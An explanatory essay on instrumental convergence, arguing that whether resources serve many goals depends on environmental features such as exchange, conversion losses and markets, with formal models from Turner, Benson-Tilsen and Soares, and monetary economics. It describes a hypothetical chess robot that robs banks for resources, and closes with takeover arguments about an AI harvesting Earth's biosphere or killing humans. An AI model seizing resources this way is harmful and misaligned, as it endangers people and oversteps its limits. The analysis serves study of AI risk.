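# What an environment must be like for resources to be useful for many different goals

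## The claim that resources help with almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful. For example, a couple saving for a house and a charity planning a vaccination campaign could both use more money. Most writing on the idea concerns artificial intelligence because, if the idea is right, a machine with a harmless goal might have a reason to gather resources, and perhaps to take them from people. But the idea applies to anything that acts towards goals, and for money or energy it sounds close to common sense.

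How much a resource helps its holder depends on what the holder can do with it in their environment, which the common-sense view leaves out. Money helps the couple, for example, because somebody will sell them a house.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives an early version of the argument. It lists several "drives" that Omohundro expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including a drive to acquire resources. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk on that paper, names the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and claims that having more of them helps "for almost all goals". His running example is a chess robot, which *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes as wanting only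 to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and hire it tutors, so Omohundro expects it to seek both, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Money and computing power are useful to this robot because its environment has chess books for sale, tutors who accept payment, and computers that can run a chess program as easily as any other program.

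Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea and gave it its standard wording. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental value as a means. Bostrom's thesis is that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

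Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He remarks that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though doing so is a fairly convergent goal for people in contemporary societies. This goal depends on the environment, since people have no reason to file where there is no tax office.

### Useful to have, worth getting

Bostrom's formulation combines the claim that certain things would help an agent that had them with the claim that agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates the two and denies that the second follows from the first. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it, and he might fail anyway.

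Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction, between what he calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Money would serve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow's reason for holding back is instead the price.

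Instrumental convergence combines two claims. The weak claim is that having certain things, including resources, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The pursuit claim is that agents with a wide range of goals will in fact try to get those things, even given the drawbacks and risks of doing so. Writers easily shift from one claim to the other. Thorstad collects three recent formulations of instrumental convergence that state only the weak claim, and Gallow points out that the common phrase "will be incentivised" to get something can mean either.

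One reply is that the gap closes for a superintelligent agent, because it could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so assuming there are few already assumes something about its desires. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and hoarding resources along the way would only delay it.

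That seems right about the milk, but desire is only part of what makes a resource hard to get. How long it takes to gather and how much of it spoils in transit are facts about the world. If the agent already had the resource, having it wouldn't hinder the errand. So the pursuit claim depends on the environment for both what the resource can do and what it takes to get it.

### What counts as a resource

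Gallow also warns against settling the matter by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then power is useful to everybody, but so, in the same sense, are cost-free birthday candles. It is easy to make the same mistake with "resource". If the word means "something useful for many goals", the weak claim is true in every possible world, so there is no question about which environments make it true.

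A resource is something an agent can hold and later use or use up to bring about outcomes. A tank of petrol is a resource, and so is a key that opens only one locker, because the definition doesn't specify how many ends a resource must serve. The capability approach, a framework in ethics and welfare economics that judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be, also treats resources as means. According to LibreTexts' *The role of resources in the capability approach*, resources matter instrumentally in this framework.

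A resource is fungible if its units are interchangeable, so that any unit can go to any of its uses. It is convertible if its holder can turn it into the different things that different goals require, at some rate and with some expense or delay. A resource can have either property without the other. Bus tokens are fungible, since a passenger can use any one of them, but all they buy is bus rides. A house is convertible because the owner can sell it and spend the proceeds on a boat or a degree, though the sale takes several months and the agent charges a fee. Houses are not fungible, since no two are quite alike.

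An option is a course of events, or a probability distribution over outcomes, that the agent can still bring about. For example, someone with a free evening and a car can go to the cinema or to the lake. Acquiring a resource can remove options as well as add them. A student who takes a night job to pay for a holiday can no longer attend evening classes. Extra options are also not always a gain. Gallow notes that choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and that having more choices than other people can cause resentment.

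### Two ways to model an agent and its world

To prove anything about these claims, researchers have to specify what the agent can do and what it wants. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. These parts describe the environment but not which states are good. The goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on. A policy picks an action for every state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a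 higher value.

Suppose a man has three possible states: resting, working and sailing. From resting, he can keep resting or start work. From working, he can go back to resting, or spend his wages on a boat and sail. Once at sea, he stays there. A day of rest is worth 1 to him, a day of work 0 and a day of sailing 3, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If he starts at rest and stays there, the total value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If he instead works the next day and then sails for good, the total is 1 + 0 + 3 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …), or 25.3, so he does better by going to work.

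If γ is 0.2 instead, he cares little about any day but today. Resting is then worth 1.25 and the boat plan 1.15, so he should stay where he is. The two plans tie at γ = 1/3. His wages would still buy the same boat, and he would be glad if someone handed them to him, but they are no longer worth a day's work.

Turner and colleagues write the sum in a way that keeps the world and the goal apart. For each policy they add up the discounted visits to each state, and only then multiply by the rewards. With γ back at 0.9:

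| State | Visits if he always rests | Visits if he works, then sails | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Working | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sailing | 0 | 8.1 | 3 |

Swapping the rewards for resting and sailing makes staying put worth 30 and the boat plan worth 11.1. This swap is a permutation of the goal, meaning that the same list of values is assigned to different states. It doesn't change either column of visits, because those depend only on the policy, the discount rate and the transitions. The formal results are based on how many such permutations favour one action over another. POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure for a state, is a normalised average, across many reward functions, of the best future value attainable from that state.

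The other model is a decision tree. The agent starts at the root, and each action leads along a branch to a further choice, a chance event or a final outcome, with no way back. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's utility times its probability if the agent does A:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome if A) × U(outcome)

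Suppose Marta can buy a ticket to the coast today, or an open ticket that lets her choose tomorrow between the coast and the mountains. With the open ticket, there is a one in ten chance that the trains are full and she stays at home. The coast is worth 10 to her, the mountains 6 and home 0. She reasons backwards from the last choice. Tomorrow she would pick the coast, so the open ticket is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The fixed ticket is better because it is worth 10. If she valued the mountains at 10 and the coast at 6, the open ticket would still be worth 9, but the fixed ticket would be worth only 6. Gallow reports that this kind of backward reasoning is the orthodox view. On a rival view, resolute choice, the agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, which gives the same answers here.

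With either set of values, the open ticket leaves Marta the larger subtree (the part of the tree still ahead of her), but whether she should want it depends on what she likes. That is why *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) asks which of two actions leading to different subtrees an expected-utility maximiser with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose.

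### One agent in two worlds

Ines has forty sacks of salt in her shed and wants to learn the cello. She does not care about salt for its own sake. In one world, a depot down the road will exchange anything a customer asks for for a sack or two of salt. In the other, salt is useless. It does not season food or melt ice, and nobody will accept it, even as a gift.

In the world with the depot, forty more sacks of salt would help Ines with her current goal, and would help just as much if she wanted a new roof or a passage to Lisbon instead. In the world without the depot, they would help with none of these goals. Her goals, intelligence and patience are the same in both worlds, and the salt is equally fungible. In Markov decision process terms, the reward function stays fixed and the transition function changes, and the weak claim about salt goes from true to false. This suggests that the weak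 claim is not about agents, though one example isn't enough to establish this.

Bostrom argues that, with mature technology, time, space, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use further resources to check repeatedly that it had really made them. This example assumes that acquiring more resources has no relevant downside for the agent. Bostrom also writes that the value of resources depends on how the agent can use them, and so on the available technology. Agents that cannot easily acquire resources, or cannot convert them into useful infrastructure, may often find that more are not worth pursuing. An agent that arrives late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach.

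The claim depends heavily on these qualifications, but the phrase "a wide range of situations" doesn't make clear how heavily. Bostrom does not say how much can be lost in conversion, or how many uses a stock must have, for the weak claim to hold. Many other worlds lie between Ines's two. The depot might keep nine of every ten sacks as its fee, or fetching the salt might take up the years in which she could have practised.

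## Money: how exchange makes one good serve many goals

The depot near Ines's house takes salt from anybody and stocks everything, but real traders are fussier. In *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875), Jevons describes a concert that Mademoiselle Zélie, a singer from Paris, gave in the Society Islands for a third of the receipts. Her share was three pigs, twenty-three turkeys, forty-four chickens, five thousand coconuts and a lot of fruit. It might have fetched 4,000 francs in Paris. But coins were scarce on the islands and she could not eat much of her share, so she fed the fruit to the pigs and poultry.

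Jevons uses the story to explain what is wrong with barter. A hunter with plenty of game may want ammunition, but the people who have ammunition may already have enough game. A swap requires each side to have what the other wants, which Jevons calls a double coincidence and expects to be rare. He adds two smaller difficulties. A hundred goods have 4,950 exchange rates, one for each pair, and traders have to keep them all consistent. And a tailor with a coat to sell can't cut off a sleeve to pay for bread. A medium of exchange, meaning a commodity that everyone will accept in order to trade it away later, deals with all three problems.

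### A hundred goods and a hundred goals

To see how much difference this makes, suppose there are n goods and n possible goals, and each goal needs one unit of a different good. If an agent holds one unit of one good, how many of the goals could it achieve?

Without exchange, a unit of an ordinary good serves one of the n goals, a share of 1/n, and a banknote serves none, because nobody can eat or wear it.

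Now suppose the agent meets k sellers, each with a different good that the agent lacks, and can make one trade. Under barter, each seller wants one particular good, equally likely to be any of the n − 1 goods that the seller doesn't have. Each seller therefore wants the agent's good with probability 1/(n − 1), and on average the agent can serve a share of (1 + k/(n − 1))/n of the goals. If every seller will take the agent's good, the share is (1 + k)/n. If the agent instead holds money that has no other use, and every seller takes it, the share is k/n.

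With 100 goods, the shares are as follows:

| Sellers | An ordinary good, under barter | A good that every seller takes | Money with no other use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 11% | 10% |
| One for every good the agent lacks | 2% | 100% | 100% |

Under barter, adding sellers of every good raises the average number of goals that one good can serve from one in a hundred to only two in a hundred, because hardly any of the sellers want what the agent has. *Monetary theory* (2015), a set of University of Helsinki lecture slides, makes the same point about chance meetings. With 100 goods, two strangers can barter in about one of every 10,000 meetings, because each has a one in a hundred chance of having what the other wants.

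The agent could do better by making several trades. Suppose Anna wants Ben's good, Ben wants Carla's and Carla wants Anna's. No two of them want each other's goods, but Anna can swap with Carla and then offer Carla's good to Ben. If all hundred goods formed one such loop, the agent could reach any of them in at most 99 trades. So in principle indirect exchange can make an ordinary good serve every goal, even without money. But the agent would have to know who wants what and keep accepting goods it has no use for except to trade.

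### Why people accept what they do not want

In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), Menger starts from the same three-way case and asks how people resolve it. He answers that some goods are easier to sell than others. He measures a good's saleableness by how readily its owner can sell it, at a convenient time, for roughly the going price. Someone who resells a book or a work of art in the same market just after buying it will get less than they paid. The loss may be a few pence on the whole sum for corn or cotton in an organised market, but it is a considerable percentage for a large quantity of cloth, and far worse for astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings.

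Much of this difference comes from the surroundings. Menger's list of causes includes how many people still want the good, what they can afford, how far the market has developed, and what political and social limits restrict its trade. Other causes, such as whether the good divides easily, keeps well and is cheap to transport, depend more on the good itself.

In Menger's account, a man brings astronomical instruments to market and wants a coat. The tailor does not want a telescope, but a corn dealer does. The man has no use for corn, but he accepts it because more people will take corn than telescopes, which brings him closer to his coat. The shrewdest traders do this first, and others copy them when they see it work. Each new person who accepts corn in order to trade it makes corn easier to sell, which gives the next person more reason to accept it. Eventually corn differs from other goods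 in kind, not just in degree. The owner of the most saleable good can get anything on the market at once, while someone who has to sell surgical instruments in a hurry gets whatever is offered. Nobody has to decree any of this. Precious metals became money because they are scarce, durable, divisible and cheap to transport, and because people everywhere already wanted them. States later improved on them by minting coins.

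Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright turned this kind of story into a mathematical model in *On money as a medium of exchange* (1989). Their model has three goods and three equally large groups of people. Each person likes only one good and makes a different one:

| Group | Likes | Makes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good 1 | good 2 |
| 2 | good 2 | good 3 |
| 3 | good 3 | good 1 |

Each person can store one unit at a time. Good 1 is the cheapest to store and good 3 the most expensive. Each period, people meet in random pairs and swap if both agree. No two people from different groups can both get what they like by swapping what they make.

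The solution is an equilibrium, a set of trading rules in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. In one equilibrium, people accept the good they like and otherwise prefer whatever is easier to store. People in group 2 then use good 1 as money. They never consume it, but they accept it from group 3 in exchange for good 3 and then trade it to group 1 for good 2.

There is also an equilibrium in which some people accept the good that is worst to store. Consider a woman in group 1 who is holding good 2 and could swap it for good 3. Storing good 3 will cost her more. But everyone in group 3 wants it, and everyone in group 3 has the good 1 that she likes. If she keeps good 2, she has to find someone in group 2, and only half of them have good 1 to give her. Guerrieri, in *Money Search*, lecture notes on the model, derives the condition for keeping good 2:

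extra storage cost of good 3 > (1 − ½) × βu/3

Here u is the value to her of consuming good 1, minus the effort of making another unit of good 2. β is a discount factor, like γ in a Markov decision process, and 1/3 is the chance of meeting someone from a given group. If u is 10 and β is 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.5. She keeps good 2 if good 3 costs 2 more per period to store, but takes good 3 if it costs only 1 more, because good 3 is easier to trade.

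When everyone in group 1 trades this way, about 59% of group 2 hold good 1, rather than half. This makes good 2 a little easier to trade and lowers the threshold to about 1.24. Between 1.24 and 1.5, neither pattern sustains itself. *More on Money as a Medium of Exchange* (Kehoe and Kiyotaki, 1991) showed that a steady equilibrium exists for all values of the costs and benefits if people can choose at random between trading rules.

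Good 3 at least has someone who wants to consume it. With fiat money, which nobody can consume, acceptance depends entirely on what people expect of each other. Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, in *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (2000), work this out in a simpler model, in which goods perish at once and people holding money can't produce anything until they have spent it. Accepting money therefore costs a trader the effort of making the good and the chance to barter in the meantime. It is worth accepting if other people accept it with a probability above

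a* = y + rc / ((1 − M)(u − c))

where u is the benefit of consuming a good, c is the cost of producing one, and M is the share of people who hold money. The chance that someone who makes what you want also wants what you make is y. The last term, r, is how heavily people discount the future over the average wait between meetings with someone who makes what they want.

If u = 2, c = 1, M = 0.5, y = 0.1 and r = 0.1, then a* = 0.1 + 0.1/0.5 = 0.3. A trader who expects others to take money less than 30% of the time should refuse it, and one who expects more should always take it. Everyone refusing money is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone accepting it. The banknote in the table above could buy any of the hundred goods if everyone accepts money but buys nothing if everyone refuses it, even though people have the same tastes and skills and meet just as often in both cases.

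Money's usefulness depends on other people accepting it, which complicates the idea that money is useful because of the environment. For a single trader, other people's willingness to take a banknote is part of the world's rules, which determine what happens when the trader hands it over. If the other traders changed their minds, those rules would change, but the trader's goal and the banknote would stay the same. Energy is different because an engine runs on petrol whether or not anyone expects it to.

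*On money as a medium of exchange* finds that whether an object serves as money depends on its intrinsic properties, such as storage costs, as well as on people's beliefs. In the model of Rupert and colleagues, people refuse an object that is too costly to hold and hoard one that is too pleasant to hold, so money has to fall between these extremes.

All of these models describe money as a solution to the problems of barter. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) objects that simulations in this tradition treat "medium of exchange" as if it meant the same as "money", and often leave out the institutions that money depends on. These are serious problems for explaining where money came from, but they matter less for explaining why money is useful for many goals, because that usefulness comes mostly from its role as a medium of exchange. Ludwig von Mises argued in *The Theory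 of Money and Credit* that money would be useless without exchange, both to an isolated man and to people living under a central authority that distributes all products and forbids them to trade.

### Fees, rising prices and missing markets

In the table, trade was free and every good was for sale. Suppose instead that every trade costs 10% of the value that changes hands. Someone with £100 can then get £90 worth of any good, so money is still useful for all hundred goals, but less so. Someone who starts with a good worth £100 has to sell it before buying another, and ends up with £81 worth. Money replaces one exchange with two, which Jevons admits seems at first to double the trouble. But the longest chain of swaps required 99 trades, which at 10% each would leave about 0.003% of the original value.

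A fee can still prevent someone from achieving an all-or-nothing goal. If Tom wants only a £100 ticket, £90 of purchasing power is useless to him, but starting with £112 would be enough to cover both the ticket and the fee. A fee makes money useless for every goal only if it takes all the money.

Prices may also rise as the agent buys. Suppose the first unit of a good costs £1, the second £2, the third £3 and so on. Then £10 buys four units and £100 buys thirteen, so ten times the money buys just over three times the goods. More money still helps anyone who wants more of the good, but each extra pound helps less. The rising price doesn't affect an agent who needs only one unit. If only five units exist, extra money stops helping once the agent has bought all five.

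A good that is not for sale limits money's usefulness in a different way. If one of the hundred goods has no market, money still serves the other 99 goals as well as before, but no amount of it helps with the remaining one. For example, money is useless to someone who wants only her sister's forgiveness. The weak claim about money still holds, because 99 goals out of a hundred is a wide range, but it would fail if most goods were not for sale.

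These numbers apply only if each goal needs just one good. If each goal needs j different goods, and every combination of j goods is somebody's goal, one missing market blocks a share of j/n of the goals. That is 1% when goals need one good each, 10% when they need ten, and half when they need fifty. If every goal needs the same thing and it can't be bought, all of them are blocked. This can easily happen, because inputs are often complementary, meaning that having more of one makes the other more useful. Ines can buy a cello and pay a teacher, but she has to do the practising herself. If she has no free time left, another £1,000 brings her no closer to playing the cello, learning Greek or training for a marathon, even though her money is as exchangeable as before.

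### Keys and chests

If a resource has only one complement, extra units are worth nothing once the complement runs out. For example, a cellar might hold five locked chests, each containing £50, and a bag of identical keys. Any key opens any chest, but then jams in the lock. With k keys and c chests, the holder can open min(k, c) chests, the smaller of the two numbers. The first five keys are worth £50 each, and the sixth is worth nothing.

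The keys are fully interchangeable, and because they lead to money, the first five help with every goal that money helps with. After that, more keys don't help, whatever the owner's goal, because the chests have run out. Finding another chest would help. Exchange can also make the sixth key useful again, if a neighbour with a locked chest of her own will buy it or a scrap dealer will give £1 for the metal.

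Sometimes a person's goal limits how much of a good is useful instead. *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, a critique of the philosopher John Rawls, compares a plan of life to climbing a particular mountain, and the things Rawls thinks everyone wants to climbing boots, which are valuable only as tools. A climber who already has good boots doesn't need another pair to climb one mountain, but someone planning ten expeditions might. The sixth key, in contrast, is useless to everyone as long as there are only five chests and nobody will buy it.

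### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls made a claim much like the weak claim about money more than three decades before Omohundro's paper. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971) asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it, their talents or what they wanted from life. They couldn't judge a principle by whether it served their own plans, because they wouldn't know what those plans were. Rawls therefore relies on what he calls primary goods, which he supposes a rational person wants more of whatever else he wants. These include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

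People who don't yet know their plans do well to ask for a larger share. Some may turn out to want less, for religious reasons for example, but Rawls argues that they don't have to accept more than they want.

Adina Schwartz took this worry further in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). She imagines a socialist who thinks that a good life consists in fulfilling work, and that more than modest wealth gets in the way of it. He could give away the surplus, but he would still have to live in a society organised around getting richer. The social changes needed for everyone to have more might make the life he wants harder to lead.

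Thomas Nagel objected in *Rawls on Justice*, published the same year, that primary goods are not equally valuable for all conceptions of a good life. They suit plans that a person can carry out more or less alone with their own share of resources. They are less useful to someone who thinks that people can live well only in a certain kind of society, such as one whose members work together towards a shared ideal. Nagel saw this as a bias towards individualism. In terms of the hundred goods, such a person needs a whole society, which nobody can sell them. So a theory may favour some plans of life through its list of useful things, even if it never mentions a particular plan.

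Schwartz and Nagel compare different plans, but Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, compares different people. Two people with the same plan and the same income may be able to do very different amounts with it, depending on their health, their body size, the climate they live in and the work they do. If Ada can walk and Boris uses a wheelchair, and both want to get around town, £1,000 will probably take Ada further. In the example with fees, it is as if Boris paid a higher fee than Ada on every purchase. His fee also depends on the town, since it would fall if the buses had ramps. Sen concludes that we should look at what goods enable people to do and not only at which goods they hold, which is the starting point of the capability approach. Bernard Williams, in *Freer than others* (London Review of Books), thinks the criticism that Rawls's primary goods are mere means to freedom can hardly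 apply to all of them, because freedom itself is on the list. This doesn't affect Sen's point about income and wealth.

Rawls replied in stages. In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), he accepted that primary goods do not serve every way of life equally, but argued that no society has room for every way of life. He also explained that by wealth he meant legal command over exchangeable means of satisfying human needs and interests, which groups can hold as well as individuals. A monastery, for example, needs a roof and bread even if its monks own nothing. This is a good reply to someone who thinks of wealth as private luxury, but it depends on the means being exchangeable, which requires a market for what the monks need.

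Rawls made the larger change in "Social unity and primary goods", his contribution to Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). There he starts from an ideal of citizens as free and equal persons who have an interest in acting justly and in being able to form, revise and pursue a view of what is good, and he takes primary goods to be what such citizens need. He no longer bases the list on what people with all sorts of plans happen to want. He confirmed this reading in the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999). To deal with differences between people, he assumed that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range, and left serious illness and disability for separate treatment. Sen did not think this was enough, because people throughout the population, not only those at the extremes, differ in what they can do with an income.

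The new foundation makes the claim about income much harder to refute, because it is now about what a certain kind of citizen needs. A hermit who has no use for money is no longer a counterexample, since he may one day want to leave his cave and would then need money.

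## A universe of regions: resources that can be moved and spent anywhere

A hermit with no one to trade with has no use for money, but he can use firewood to heat his cave, boil water and bake bread. A resource can therefore serve many goals without trade, as long as its holder can carry it to wherever he needs it and use it there. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of an agent in this position, built to formalise Omohundro's argument about drives.

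In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, resources are things the agent holds, spends and gains. Thorstad notes that most later theorems build instead on Turner and colleagues' model. That model does not represent resources separately, so having more money means being in a different state.

### Regions and a common pool

The universe consists of n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action aᵢ for it. A transition function Tᵢ gives the region's next state:

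next sᵢ = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ)

What happens in one region never changes the state of another directly. Regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources.

At each step, the agent can divide some or all of the pool among the regions, without giving the same item to two of them. Its choice of actions in a region depends on what it has put there. For example, it may need timber in a region to build a house there. A second function, Tᴿᵢ, gives the resources that come back from region i. These depend on what the agent put in, what it did and what state the region was in. The pool at the next step is then:

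next pool = (everything the agent did not allocate) ∪ (everything that comes back from the regions)

The agent uses up a log by burning it, but it can use a hammer again, and a mine yields more resources than the agent put in. Techniques and machines also count as resources, because having them makes new actions possible. The model can also represent space travel, if the agent can't act in a distant region until it has spent the resources the journey requires.

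A strategy lists the agent's actions and allocations at every step, up to a final halt. It is feasible if the agent uses only resources it has and takes only actions those resources allow. Halting is always possible and needs no resources.

The agent's utility is a sum over regions, and only the final state counts:

U(s) = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ)

The agent picks a feasible strategy with the highest utility. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of that region. Anything it does there then serves only its goals in other regions.

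### Burning bits for energy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and adds one unit of energy to the pool. It can also spend one unit per region to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The agent values 1s, and weights each region by how much a 1 there is worth.

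Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. Region a starts as 0000, and each 1 in it adds 1 to the agent's utility. Region h starts as 1011, and the agent is indifferent to what it contains. The pool starts empty.

If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn some of a's bits to pay for flipping the others. The best it can do is burn two and flip two, for a score of 2. Energy from h spares it this sacrifice:

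| Bits burned in h | Best score in a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

The first unit from h doesn't help by itself. With that unit, the agent can burn one of a's bits and flip two others, but then the only way to get the resources to flip the fourth bit is to burn that bit.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this result. If the other regions contain at least m zeros between them, and the agent cares about all of those regions, every optimal strategy burns all of h's bits or all but one. Suppose the agent finishes with two bits in h unburned. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could have done better by burning one of the two and flipping that 0. If none remains, it must have burned a bit elsewhere for energy. It could have done better by burning one of h's two bits instead, and burning the other to make the spared bit a 1.

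The proof tacitly assumes that the agent starts with no energy. With four units already in the pool, the agent could turn every bit of a into a 1 and would have no use for h.

### Three theorems about taking

An action is null if it brings back nothing beyond what the agent put in. It preserves resources if everything the agent put in comes back. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is not null. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with, such as burning a bit. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that plan leaves unused.

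**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and some optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch in i. Then there is an optimal strategy with a non-null action in i.

The proof starts with an optimal strategy that takes nothing from region i, then adds the cheap lunch to it. The pool is never smaller than before, so the agent can still do everything it had planned in the other regions. Those regions end up in the same states, and the agent doesn't care about region i, so the total utility is unchanged.

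This only establishes that taking costs the agent nothing. The next theorem gives it a reason to take.

**Theorem 2.** Let u be the best value the agent can get outside region i without resources from i. Suppose a plan b for the other regions has U(b) > u, and a compatible cheap lunch in i supplies the resources that b needs. If the agent is indifferent to i, every optimal strategy has a non-null action in i.

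Because the agent is indifferent to i, that region adds the same constant to the value of every strategy. A strategy that takes nothing from i is worth at most u plus this constant. The cheap lunch and b together are worth more, U(b) plus the constant. In the example, u is 2 and U(b) is 4.

**Theorem 3.** Let Δuᵢ be the largest difference that the state of region i can make to the agent's utility. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds for an agent that cares about region i if U(b) > u + Δuᵢ.

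Now let each 1 in h be worth w. The region can contain anything from no 1s to four, so Δu is 4w, and the condition is 4 > 2 + 4w, or w < 0.5. Working out the best strategy for each value of w gives:

| Value of a 1 in h | Bits burned in h | Final 1s in h | Final 1s in a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Theorem 3's condition is sufficient but not necessary. It compares the gain with the worst that could happen to h, so it doesn't cover values between 0.5 and 1, where the agent still burns two bits. Above 1, the energy flows the other way, with the agent burning two of a's bits and spending one of the two units to turn h's single 0 into a 1.

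Thorstad (2024) emphasizes this reversal in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The weights come from outside the model, presumably from whoever designs the agent, and the designers could give a high weight to the region where people live. He finds the results about indifferent agents unsurprising and compares them to his own grinding of coffee beans, which he cares little about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves write that they did not intend the model to be surprising.

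Their further conclusion that the agent in the Bit Universe does not leave h alone, whatever its values, is too strong. If h starts as 1111 and each 1 there is worth 2 to the agent, it loses 2 by burning a bit and gains at most 1, so it leaves the region unchanged. But their underlying worry doesn't depend on this conclusion. The people living in h may care about something other than the number of 1s, and an agent with its own preferences about the region will rearrange it to suit them.

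### Plenty elsewhere

Even if the universe is full of resources, a powerful agent in the model can still gain by taking those in the region where people live, because the pool combines what comes back from every region and emptying one region doesn't stop the agent from emptying another. This addresses the objection that the agent could get what it needs elsewhere. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* applies the same reasoning to the Earth, arguing that an AI could harvest both the sun and the biosphere, so it would have reason to harvest the biosphere if that yielded more energy than it took. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the energy in sunlight at about 10⁷ joules per square metre of land per day, and the chemical energy in living things at about 10⁸ joules per square metre.

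MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares a superintelligence letting the Earth keep its sunlight to a billionaire giving away $77. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light, and $77 is about the same fraction of $170 billion. The billionaire won't hand over the money just because he can afford to.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* draws the opposite conclusion from equally small numbers. The commenter guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one in a trillion, so even a tiny preference about whether people survive would outweigh the gain. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise estimates that keeping people alive would probably use well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach.

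Both sides can appeal to Theorem 3. If utility is proportional to resources, and an agent with all the sun's light gets a utility of 1, the Earth's share of that light is worth 0.00000000045. An agent that is exactly indifferent to the Earth takes that share, but the theorem no longer guarantees this if the state of the Earth matters to the agent by more than 0.00000000045. The two sides roughly agree about how little there is to gain, so their dispute is about the agent's goals.

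### Changing the environment one feature at a time

The other cases again use the agent that is indifferent to h. The table shows its best possible score in a after one change to the original example.

| Change | Best score if it takes from h | Best score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Energy from h works only in h | 2 | 2 |
| Half of h's energy is lost on the way to a | 3 | 2 |
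| Three quarters is lost on the way | 2 | 2 |
| Burning a bit in h uses up two units of energy | 1 | 2 |
| Burning a bit in h also destroys a bit in a | 2 | 2 |
| There are only three steps before the final halt | 2 | 2 |
| Region a starts as 1111 | 4 | 4 |

The original example has a common pool and free movement, so a unit of energy from h is as useful in a as one of a's own. A hot spring, by contrast, can heat a house built beside it but not one in the next valley. If h's energy works only in h, the agent gains nothing from it, but the agent also loses nothing by burning h's bits. It is therefore indifferent to going there, so Theorem 1 still applies and some optimal strategies strip the region.

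Losses on the way make less difference at first. If half the energy disappears, burning all of h's bits still delivers two units to a, enough to raise the score to 3. If three quarters disappears, only one unit arrives, which is useless here. The pool also keeps unspent resources indefinitely without using any up. If energy leaked away before the next step, it would be useless even in the region it came from.

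Extraction can also use up more resources than it yields. If burning a bit in h takes two units and returns one, the agent loses a unit for each bit it burns. It then has a positive reason to leave h alone, because the lost unit would have helped in a. In *New paper* (2015), its announcement of the paper, MIRI says that agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they don't care about, provided that the resources are worth more than what is used to extract them.

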